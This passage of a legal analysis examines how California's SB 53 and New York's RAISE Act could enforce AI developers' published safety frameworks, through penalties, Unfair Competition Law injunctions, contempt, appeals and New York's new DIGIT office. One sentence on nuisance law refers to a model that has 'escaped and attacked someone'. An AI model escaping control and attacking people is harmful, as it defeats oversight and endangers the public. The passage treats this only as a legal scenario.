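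Someone would also have to enforce the duty, usually shareholders suing the directors on the company's behalf. They would first have to overcome the board's control over whether the company sues, and they would have to show a loss. If the company gained $100 million from the breach and paid $2 million in penalties, a court would have to decide whether the directors could subtract the gain from the damages. Shareholders who had profited might not sue.

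The directors could also lawfully amend the framework before training continues. Their duty to obey the law applies to whatever text is in force, so a careful board would reject the memo and ask for an amendment. This constrains the company but doesn't necessarily stop the training run.

### Lawsuits, insurance and investors

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic mentioned only "monetary penalties" as the consequence of breaking a framework. A discovered breach could have other financial consequences, which the formula leaves out. If *L* is their total cost, fines and these other costs together deter a breach when *p* × (*n* × *F* + *L*) > *G*. With a 25 percent chance of paying and one maximum penalty, *L* would have to exceed $399 million for the expected cost to outweigh a $100 million gain.

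Private lawsuits could cost that much after a disaster. If a model that should have been paused helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims could use the failure to pause as evidence of negligence. In California, breaking a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. A developer would reply that SB 53 requires it to make disclosures and follow its own document, and does not set a standard of care for victims to invoke. The victims would also have to prove that the failure to pause caused their losses. Because only people who were harmed could sue, this risk adds little to the cost of a breach that the developer expects to be harmless.

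California law bars insurers from covering losses from a policyholder's willful acts. A developer would probably have to pay the penalty for a deliberate breach from its own funds, and might lose insurance cover for related lawsuits. Insurers could charge more to cover the company and its directors in future. But directors' policies often exclude deliberate illegality only after a court has made a final finding of it, so a company that settles without admitting anything may keep its cover. Insurers also can't raise premiums over a breach they don't know about.

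Federal securities law adds another risk for a publicly traded developer. A $1 million penalty would be too small to matter to most investors, but the breach behind it might matter a great deal, for example if the company had to withdraw an important model. If the developer told investors that it complied with its safety framework while its executives knew otherwise, shareholders who bought at an inflated price could sue for their losses. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall in the share price erases $5 billion in market value, which is 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty. The company would pay only the amount of any judgment or settlement, which is usually a small part of the fall.

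Securities law also has limits. A public company generally doesn't have to disclose undiscovered wrongdoing unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. Instead of saying that it always follows its framework, it could warn that it "may fail to comply" with new AI laws. That warning would be misleading if the company already knew it had failed, but investors would have little basis for a claim if it was still complying when it published the warning.

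## Could a California court order a halt to training or deployment?

A California court could probably order a developer to stop training or releasing a model in breach of its SB 53 framework, but the court would have to rely on another law. The most promising is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows courts to issue injunctions against business practices that violate other statutes. Even then, the developer might be able to end the order by amending its framework.

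### The case against an injunction

The enforcement section of SB 53, as reproduced by Public.law, gives only one consequence for breaking a framework, a civil penalty that only the Attorney General can seek. The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), however, lets an employee who suffers retaliation ask for an injunction before trial, and the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence, and the developer cannot suspend the order by appealing. A developer would argue that the legislature chose to leave injunctions out for frameworks, because it provided for them in such detail for whistleblowers.

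Senator Wiener's earlier bill supports this argument. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as penalties. The April draft was more specific. It would have let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights, though only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also mentioned an order for a full shutdown. SB 53 has no such clause for frameworks.

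The California Legislature also chose different remedies for different violations in *SB 942*, a 2024 bill on identifying AI-generated content. A company that provides a covered AI system faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, while a licensee that keeps using a system after losing its licence can be sued for an injunction.

The developer could also cite a general rule in California's *Civil Code § 3369*, which bars courts from granting an injunction "to enforce a penalty" except in a case of nuisance or where another law provides for it. In *Leider v. Lewis* (2017), the California Supreme Court applied the related ban on enforcing criminal laws by injunction to a taxpayer's lawsuit over the treatment of elephants at the Los Angeles Zoo. The developer would argue that the Attorney General is likewise trying to use an injunction to enforce a penalty.

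These are good reasons to think SB 53 itself does not authorize an injunction against breaking a framework, but they do not show that the Act bars an injunction available under another law.

### The route through the UCL

The Attorney General's argument depends on six steps, some of which are much better established than others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. | Settled by the text |
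| The UCL treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. | Settled |
| A court can issue a UCL injunction even if the other statute provides only a penalty. | Settled |
| A developer that breaks its own framework commits an unlawful business practice. | Untested, but likely |
| SB 53's penalty section does not exclude a UCL injunction. | Untested, but likely |
| A judge would use the injunction to stop a release or a training run. | Untested and much less certain |

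Section 5(c) of SB 53 makes the Act's duties cumulative with duties under other laws and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) was existing law when the legislature passed SB 53.

The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business acts and practices. Courts "borrow" the rules of other statutes to decide what is unlawful. In the California Supreme Court's *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), the plaintiff used the UCL to seek an injunction against a supermarket chain that allegedly sold cigarettes to children. The chain argued that the state's tobacco laws already formed a complete and exclusive system of enforcement. The court rejected this argument because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL, not the tobacco laws.

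The power to issue the order comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17203* (2023), which covers anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The law generally bans using injunctions to enforce penalties, but *Business and Professions Code section 17202* (2023) expressly makes an exception for unfair competition. According to the law firm Severson, the court in *Leider* confirmed that the legislature meant to keep this exception when it amended the ban in 1977.

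For the fourth step, the Attorney General would rely on SB 53's requirement that a large developer "shall" comply with its framework. Unlike ordinary contract law, SB 53 makes compliance a statutory duty and attaches a penalty to a breach, so the developer would have a weak argument if it replied that a framework is a private document and that breaking it is no more unlawful than breaking a contract.

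If SB 53 covers only the FCF, the argument would not work for a promise that appears only in Anthropic's RSP. The Attorney General could instead claim that the promise deceived the public, which would be a fraudulent practice under the UCL. But a court could remedy that by ordering Anthropic to correct its statement, without ordering it to pause.

### Does the penalty section exclude the UCL?

The developer's best chance is probably at the fifth step. A plaintiff cannot use the UCL to get around a legislature's decision to prohibit a lawsuit. But in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court set a demanding test for finding such a decision. Some provision of the other statute must "actually 'bar'" the lawsuit or clearly permit the conduct, and the statute's failure to provide for the lawsuit is not enough.

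SB 53 neither authorizes nor prohibits a court order halting training or deployment. Its penalty section restricts who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", but doesn't mention injunctions. The law does not permit a developer to ignore its own framework.

The California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) involved an even clearer choice by a legislature. Customers accused the bank of breaking federal rules on what it had to tell savers. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue for damages under those rules, and a 2001 bill to restore it failed. The bank argued that Congress had plainly decided against private enforcement. The court nevertheless allowed the customers' UCL claim because Congress had left in place a clause preserving consistent state laws. It added that the failed bill did not show what Congress intended for claims under state law.

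The same reasoning would help the Attorney General explain why SB 1047 had an injunction clause and SB 53 doesn't. The legislature may have chosen to keep the UCL's general injunction without creating a new one for frameworks. The developer could answer that SB 1047 had both an injunction clause and a savings clause almost identical to SB 53's, so Wiener must have thought the savings clause was not enough. But legislatures often restate remedies that other laws already provide, and the express clause would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction without arguing about the UCL.

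Some statutes rule out that argument. Business and Professions Code section 4381, part of California's pharmacy law, provides that a violation "is an act of unfair competition". The Attorney General's case is less certain because SB 53 has no such provision, but *Stop Youth Addiction* and *Rose* show that he does not need one.

A judge who accepted all this could still decline to act. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeal court declined to use the UCL to decide how health plans should share financial risk with doctors and hospitals, because doing so would have involved it in complex economic policy. A developer would argue that the pace of AI research is also a matter for legislators. If the framework contained a precise promise, the Attorney General could fairly reply that the judge would only have to hold the developer to it. The judge would have more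 reason to decline if the promise depended on whether a risk was "acceptable".

### Could the Attorney General sue without the UCL?

The California Supreme Court recognized in *D'Amico v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1974) that the Attorney General also has a general power to bring any civil action on the state's behalf that he considers necessary to enforce the law and protect the public, unless the legislature has restricted that power. This would help if a developer claimed that SB 53 allowed him to sue only for money. But the power to sue does not guarantee a particular remedy, and without the UCL he would again face the ban on injunctions to enforce a penalty.

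The ban has an express exception for public nuisance. To use it, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, or threatened to. If the model were still in training and had hurt nobody, he would need experts to show that the danger was real, whereas under SB 53 he could compare the developer's conduct with its promise. Nuisance law is better suited to a model that has already escaped and attacked someone. Bonta used it, together with the UCL, in his lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

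### Who else could sue?

Officials other than the Attorney General could sue a developer under the UCL. California Business and Professions Code section 17204 allows suits by district attorneys and by the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, so that city's attorney could sue it even if the Attorney General did not.

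SB 53's wording reserves only the Act's own penalty for the Attorney General, but the developer would argue that it reserves all enforcement, because the Attorney General can apply one policy to the whole state. A local prosecutor who asked only for an injunction would probably overcome that argument. One who also asked for the UCL's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation would be more vulnerable to it, because that request is closer to what SB 53 reserves, and a court might object to a second set of penalties for the same breach.

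Private plaintiffs would have a much harder time. The California Supreme Court's *In re Tobacco II Cases* explains that until 2004, people could bring UCL claims on behalf of the general public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair competition. The company that brought the cigarette case had lost neither, so it could not bring the same case today.

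Suppose a developer secretly keeps training a model after promising to stop. Nobody has bought the model yet, so no customer could claim to have lost money on it. A rival that kept its own promise to pause and later lost business might claim a loss, but it would have to show that the breach caused the loss, rather than a better product or a lower price.

A customer would have a better claim about a released model. For example, a business might pay for access because the developer falsely reported that an outside laboratory had tested the safeguards. But the law firm Seyfarth reads *Rose* and a companion case as barring private claims based on unlawful conduct where the legislature specifically meant to prevent private lawsuits. A developer would cite the words "only by the Attorney General" as evidence of that intent. The customer would be safer claiming that the statement was fraudulent,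 though a court would then probably order the developer to correct the statement or refund the money.

### Getting an order before trial

A trial could take years, and a training run may last only months, so the Attorney General would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Before granting one, a judge normally considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

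The government has an advantage when it seeks an injunction under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over which wastes a company could put in a disposal site. The California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, in which case the judge compares the actual harms on both sides.

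It is unclear whether this presumption would apply to a breach of a framework. The presumption exists because lawmakers have already decided that the prohibited conduct is harmful enough to stop. A developer could argue that the legislature made no such decision about broken frameworks, since SB 53 provides only a penalty for them, while the UCL specifically provides for injunctions.

The presumption could easily decide the case. Suppose experts estimate that training without the promised security controls creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, and a developer worth hundreds of billions could probably show that an 11-week delay would cost it more. A judge would not have to decide by comparing expected dollar losses, and might give much more weight to possible deaths than to lost revenue. But the Attorney General would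 much rather start with the presumption than prove a small risk of a disaster that has never happened.

The best-known recent example is *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020). The Attorney General and three city attorneys accused Uber and Lyft of breaking a new state law by treating their drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. On 10 August 2020, a San Francisco judge ordered both companies to stop doing so while the case continued. The Court of Appeal upheld the order on 22 October. The appeal court gave little weight to the cost of complying with the law, even though the companies said they would have to rebuild their businesses.

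The case shows that a California court will order a large technology company to change a central part of its business before trial. But the Attorney General's position was stronger there than it would be in a case about a missed pause. The law on drivers expressly authorized him to seek an injunction, and the legislature had written the standard. The companies' conduct was public, and the state could identify the people it harmed, such as drivers who received no overtime pay or sick leave. In a case about a missed pause, the developer would have written the standard, its conduct would be secret, and it might not have harmed anyone yet.

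### Stopping a release

A court could stop a release more easily than a training run, at least if the Attorney General acted before the release. If a developer has promised in its framework to get an outside test before deployment, a judge can order it not to deploy the model until that test is finished. Such an order is short, the public can see whether the developer obeys it, and nobody loses access to a model they already rely on.

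The Attorney General might not have time to ask for such an order. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so the report may be his first sign of a problem. Without a tip from an employee, he would usually be asking the court to withdraw a model that customers were already using. Hospitals, software companies and government agencies might have built services on it, and the judge would have to consider the harm to them as well as to the developer. The judge could limit that harm by restricting only the dangerous uses or by giving customers time to switch to an older model.

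Anthropic could comply with an order to withdraw a Claude model by switching off access, because it does not publish the models' weights. Such an order would achieve little if a developer had published a model's weights for anyone to download, since a court cannot recover every copy.

### Stopping a training run

An order to stop training is harder to define. If a judge ordered a developer "to stop training the model", the developer could finish the main training run and call the next stage "fine-tuning", or start a new run from a saved copy and call it a different model. SB 1047 would have made such an order somewhat easier to write, because its final version defined a full shutdown to include stopping the training of a covered model. SB 53 does not define training, but the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward whether a model qualifies as a frontier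 model. A judge could name those stages in the order.

A California court can order Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, to stop a training run in another state, because an injunction binds the company and its managers wherever they are. Anthropic might respond that the UCL does not cover conduct outside California. That argument would be weaker if its executives were in San Francisco when they decided to continue the run.

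Stopping a training run does less permanent damage than a developer might claim, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. The developer would still pay for idle computers and could fall behind competitors. If competitors were close, it might argue that falling behind would be irreparable harm, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give that argument from a company that had promised to accept such a delay.

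### An order to comply or an order to stop

Judges would probably prefer to order the developer to keep its promise. The UCL allows orders that are "necessary" to prevent the unlawful practice. If the unlawful practice is training without the promised security controls, an order not to train until the controls are in place is enough.

In the earlier example, in which a developer kept training a model for 11 weeks before finishing its security controls, a judge could write either of these orders:

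- **An order to stop:** The developer shall not train the model.
- **An order to comply:** The developer shall not conduct any further training of the model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, until a senior officer has sworn that the security controls described in its published framework are in operation.

The order to comply ends when the developer does what it promised, so the judge does not have to decide how much security is enough or supervise the company for years. It is also easier to defend on appeal because the developer chose the condition. The two orders initially have the same effect on the developer, since both require it to stop.

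A court could order a halt only if the framework states a pause condition specific enough to enforce. An injunction must be clear enough for the defendant to know what would violate it. A court could hardly order a developer "to pause if it concludes that the risk is too high", because the developer could obey by concluding that the risk was acceptable.

The financial penalty for disobeying a UCL injunction is small. *Business and Professions Code section 17207* (California Legislature, 2023) sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for an intentional violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If the developer ignored the order for all 77 days, the maximum would be $462,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

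But a judge can also hold people in contempt. Each act of contempt can bring a fine of up to $1,000, up to five days in jail, or both. Someone who is able to do what the order requires but refuses can be jailed until they do it. An executive who might treat a fine on the company as a business expense would take the threat of jail more seriously. The UCL also lets a judge appoint a receiver to take control of part of the business, though a court would be very unlikely to do so over a training run.

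### Ending the order by amending the framework

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, so a developer under a court order to pause could delete the promise the order depends on, then ask the judge to lift the order. California judges can change or dissolve an injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, and the developer would argue that it no longer has a duty to pause. It would have to keep obeying the order until the judge changed or lifted it.

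Uber and Lyft escaped their injunction in a similar way. On 3 November 2020, 12 days after the companies lost their appeal, California voters passed Proposition 22, which the companies had sponsored and which let them treat their drivers as independent contractors. The companies and their allies had spent about $200 million on the campaign. A developer covered by SB 53 would need only a decision by its board, or by whoever else its framework authorizes to amend the framework.

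Before lifting the order, the judge could require proof that the developer had followed its own rules for amending the framework and had published the new text with an honest justification. She might also require the developer to give the Attorney General two weeks' notice before resuming training, so that he could consider a nuisance claim. But if the amendment was valid, she would have little basis under SB 53 for keeping the pause in force, because a UCL injunction prevents unlawful practices and the training would no longer be unlawful. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the earlier breach.

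A settlement could last longer. If the Attorney General had strong evidence of a breach, the developer might agree to a court judgment requiring it to keep its pause condition for, say, three years. The developer could then no longer remove the condition just by editing its framework, because it would need the court's permission to change the judgment. This may be the most realistic way for a pause condition to become an enforceable court order, but it requires the developer's consent.

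### What happens on appeal

Whether the developer must obey the order during an appeal depends on how the judge writes it. In California, an appeal automatically suspends a mandatory injunction, which requires a defendant to take action that changes the existing situation, but not a prohibitory injunction, which only forbids something. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the California Supreme Court found that an order for the board to undo an appointment was mandatory.

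No rule in SB 53 changes this for frameworks. The Act's ban on suspending an injunction during an appeal applies only to whistleblower cases.

| Order | Would an appeal suspend it automatically? |
|---|---|
| Do not release the model until an outside laboratory has tested it. | No |
| Do not continue training until the security controls are in place. | Probably not, though the developer would argue that halting a run changes the existing situation |
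| Withdraw a model that customers already use. | Quite possibly |
| Hire a laboratory and complete the promised test within 30 days. | Yes |

Although an order to stop training is harder to define and check, it might therefore take effect sooner than an order to withdraw a released model. This gives the Attorney General another reason to phrase his request as a ban on training until a condition is met, rather than as a demand that the developer build something.

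Even when an order remains in force, the developer can ask the Court of Appeal to suspend it. Uber and Lyft did this in August 2020. The court suspended their order hours after Lyft announced that it would stop operating in California that night. In return, the companies had to prepare plans to comply if they lost. The suspension lasted through the appeal, so neither company had to reclassify its drivers before the vote on Proposition 22.

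The Court of Appeal upheld that injunction 73 days after the trial judge issued it, which is fast for an appeal. The breach in the training example lasted 77 days. Even if the Attorney General had learned of the breach on the first day and won an injunction within a week, a suspension as long as the one the Court of Appeal gave Uber and Lyft would have delayed the order until after the developer finished its security controls.

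## What does New York's RAISE Act add?

From 1 January 2027, New York will impose much the same duty on Anthropic as California does now. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Like SB 53, it does not require the framework to contain a pause condition. The Act adds a second Attorney General who can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to publish or comply, higher penalties for repeat violations, and a new state office that can write rules. The rules could matter more than the penalties, because they might make developers write more specific frameworks than California requires.

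### How the ban on dangerous releases disappeared

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, Senate bill S. 6953-B, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

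According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the 2025 bill also required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a reader to readily determine whether the developer had followed it. A clause such as "we will deploy if we judge that the risk is acceptably low" might well have failed that test.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to change it through a follow-up law, which New York calls a chapter amendment. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also announced in the memorandum a new office to receive incident reports, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal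 Preemption Debate* (2025).

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment on 8 January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The legislature passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment repealed the 2025 law's entire article and replaced it with a new one, mostly in California's wording. The new article, which the New York State Senate has published in full, covers sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law. It omits the 2025 law's ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and its rule that readers must be able to check a protocol readily.

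Section 1428 contains the one remaining ban on developing and deploying models. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The ban applies even to harmless models, and a developer that has met both conditions could still release a very dangerous model if its framework allowed it.

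Hochul said the law created a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Government Technology. That makes compliance easier for developers, but it also means New York adopted SB 53's central weakness of letting the company write the standard.

### The two laws side by side

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with group revenue above $500 million | The same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
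| Must the developer comply with it? | Yes | Yes |
| What it must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
| Changing it | Review every year; publish a material modification and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
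| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces the framework duty | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
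| Injunctions against breaking a framework | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| Private lawsuits | Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty | The Act creates no right to sue |
| Rules on frameworks | No express power | The office may make rules to implement the Act |
| Registration | None | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes |
| Federal standards | The state may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting | The same |
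| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |

The federal standards in the table would replace only the state's incident reporting rules. If New York accepted a federal reporting system, Anthropic would send the state copies of its federal reports, but would still have to publish and comply with its framework.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but it would not help the state discover a missed pause. Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and none of them covers a developer that keeps training after its framework requires it to stop. The deadline still makes it harder for a developer to delay a report while it investigates, because the 72 hours can start before the developer is certain. A warning to the police within 24 hours does not replace the report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá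 a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Confidential summaries of internal-use risk may be more useful. SB 53 doesn't clearly let California's Office of Emergency Services pass them to the Attorney General. New York's office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. If a summary showed that engineers were using a model that should have been on hold, the state Attorney General's office could learn this without a tip from an employee.

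New York's law gives employees less protection than California's. The final Act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Attorney General Letitia James has nevertheless asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports. Workers who do so would have to rely on New York's general labor law for protection against retaliation.

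### Does New York's law reach a training run elsewhere?

Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's text limits the RAISE Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The act clearly covers a model that Anthropic sells to customers there, but it might not cover one still in training.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model in another state, under the direction of staff in San Francisco, and breaks a promise in its framework to stop training. If nobody in New York has worked on the model or can use it, Anthropic could argue that the RAISE Act does not yet apply. New York's Attorney General would have a good answer if a few engineers in New York had helped with the training, because the model would have been partly developed there.

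Once Anthropic releases the model in New York, the Attorney General could also argue that the Act covers the model from then on and that the earlier training breached the framework for it. Anthropic would reply that the Act did not apply when the breach happened. The Act's text does not settle this, but New York would have a stronger case enforcing a promise not to release a model than a promise not to train one.

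### Does "in detail" require more than California does?

New York's legislature copied California's ten topics but changed the sentence that introduces them. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

A developer might write only this about its release decisions: "Before each release, our leadership reviews our risk assessments and the adequacy of our safeguards." That might be enough in California, but New York's Attorney General could argue that it doesn't explain how the review works, including who takes part, what evidence they see, and what happens if the safeguards fall short. If a court agreed, the developer would have failed to publish a "compliant document" and could owe a penalty even if it had followed its framework exactly.

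But the wording lets the state object to vagueness, not to low standards. The developer could add two pages about the committee and its agenda, then say that the chief executive makes the final decision and may approve a release whatever the committee finds. That would describe a permissive process in detail.

If Anthropic used one framework in both states and added a more detailed clause to satisfy New York, California's Attorney General could enforce that clause too.

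### The new office and its rules

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), will carry out the RAISE Act. DFS mainly regulates banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act but had not said how many people the office would employ, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Large developers will pay the office's running costs in proportional shares.

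A new research center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Their review could expose a weak framework early, but the Act does not let DIGIT reject a framework or inspect the company that wrote it.

Section 1429 gives DIGIT its main power, which is to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Under the same section, the office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident or the transmission of frameworks to the office.

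| Possible rule | Could DIGIT adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Send the office every version of the framework | Yes, almost certainly. The Act names this example. |
| State in the framework what happens if safeguards are not ready | Probably, as an explanation of what "in detail" means |
| Tell the office when a model first crosses one of the developer's own thresholds | Probably, as an additional reporting requirement |
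| Promise in the framework to stop training or hold back a release | Probably not |
| Never weaken a framework | Probably not. The Act itself allows modifications. |

The first of these rules would address a practical problem in California, where Anthropic has removed earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) from its website. If DIGIT required developers to submit each version on the day it took effect, the state would know which clause applied on the day of a release, and a developer could hardly claim that its board had secretly changed the clause a week earlier.

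A rule could do even more to enforce pause conditions if it required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own risk thresholds. DIGIT could then learn, for example, that a model had crossed the threshold for cyberattacks, read the developer's promise to stop training, and ask whether training had stopped. California's legislature considered this reporting requirement but left it out of SB 53. In New York, the section that lets DIGIT "consider" additional requirements also gives it power to adopt rules, and considering requirements would be pointless if DIGIT could never adopt them. A developer would therefore have only a weak argument that DIGIT can't impose them.

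The second rule is more difficult. DIGIT could say that a detailed account of release decisions must explain what the developer does when its safeguards are inadequate. The developer would still choose the answer, and could either promise to wait or say that it would release the model anyway. Few companies would want to publish that they would release it anyway, so a disclosure rule might lead more developers to adopt pause conditions without requiring them to.

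If DIGIT went further and ordered developers to promise a pause, they would probably challenge the rule in court. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, limited this kind of rulemaking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A state health council had restricted indoor smoking after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The court struck down the rules because the council had made broad policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Developers would point out that the legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and then repealed it, which would make it hard for an agency to restore the ban by rule.

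Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority "broad". The rulemaking power does look broad over information, but the enforcement power is much narrower. DIGIT can penalize a company that does not register, files false information or fails to pay its share, but only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalty for breaking a framework. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement or correct false information. Anthropic earned that much in about half a second at the revenue rate Reuters reported in August.

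DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so the public will be able to see whether Anthropic formally accepts that it is a large developer. So far, the company has only spoken and acted as though it were one.

### Could New York's Attorney General stop a release?

The RAISE Act provides for a civil penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, but does not mention injunctions. Section 1424 preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", as SB 53 does, so the Attorney General could seek an injunction under another law.

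The Attorney General's best option is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the statute behind the state's civil fraud case against Donald Trump. It lets her ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in running a business. The illegality can be a violation of another statute, even one whose only remedy is a penalty. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) works in much the same way, with the main difference that it covers even a single unlawful act.

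That requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because under section 63(12) conduct is "repeated" if it affects more than one person, and illegality is "persistent" if the business continues it.

| Breach | Repeated or persistent? |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps training for 11 weeks after its framework required it to stop. | Probably persistent, because the breach continues every day |
| It releases a model to millions of users without a promised outside test. | Probably repeated, because the release affects many people |
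| It finishes one internal evaluation three days late. | Probably neither, if this happens once and affects no one outside |

Unlike the RAISE Act, Section 63(12) also lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas before she sues. She could demand test results and training logs while deciding whether there had been a breach.

In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), the Court of Appeals held that the Attorney General does not have to prove irreparable harm to win a permanent injunction under this law. She has to show a reasonable likelihood that the violation will continue. This would help her if a model had not yet hurt anyone. Before granting an order ahead of trial, though, a judge would probably still weigh the harm to each side, as in California.

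An injunction against a clear breach seems available in New York, though no court has considered the question. The developer would argue that the legislature chose only a penalty. Section 1424 is a strong reply, since section 63(12) was already law when the legislature wrote section 1424. The RAISE Act also does not state that its penalty is the only remedy.

A New York order might have less effect than a California one, because Anthropic is based in San Francisco and a New York judge might limit the order to the company's business in New York. Anthropic could then block customers there and keep selling the model everywhere else. Losing New York's banks, law firms and hospitals would be expensive, but it would not pause development.

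Section 63(12) could also allow the Attorney General to recover profits, which the RAISE Act's penalties do not cover. In *People v. Ernst & Young* (2014), a New York appeal court held that the Attorney General could seek disgorgement under this section, which requires a company to give up the profit it made from the wrong. If Anthropic earned $100 million by releasing a model a month early in breach of its framework, a court could in principle take far more than the $1 million penalty. The Attorney General would have to show which profits came from the breach, and the sum would have to stay within constitutional limits. In August 2025, an appeal court threw out a judgment of about half a billion dollars in the Trump case as an excessive fine.

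### Promises outside the framework

New York's general laws might also cover promises that appear only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Section 63(12) defines fraud to include a "false promise", and New York courts have generally asked whether the conduct tended to mislead, without requiring the Attorney General to prove an intent to deceive. That standard is easier to meet than the RAISE Act's rule against false statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic would answer that the RSP warns readers that it may change. If the Attorney General won, the court would be more likely to order a correction than a pause.

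A newer law, the FAIR Business Practices Act, lets New York's Attorney General sue over unfair or abusive business conduct as well as deception. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), only the Attorney General can bring claims over unfair or abusive conduct, and she no longer has to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers or affected the public at large.

This resembles the FTC's power over unfair practices, which the FTC has used against companies that had made no relevant promise. New York could try a similar claim against a developer that released a dangerous model, whatever the developer's framework said and even if the developer had followed it. The state would have to prove that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, and a small chance of a catastrophe might not be enough.

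### One breach, two penalties

Anthropic created the FCF for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so it will probably use the same document in New York. Suppose Anthropic promises in the FCF that an outside laboratory will test certain safeguards before release. In March 2027, it releases a model in both states without the test and falsely states in its transparency report that it followed the FCF. Anthropic then does the same with its next model.

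| Violations so far | California maximum | New York maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release without the test | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| First false report | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
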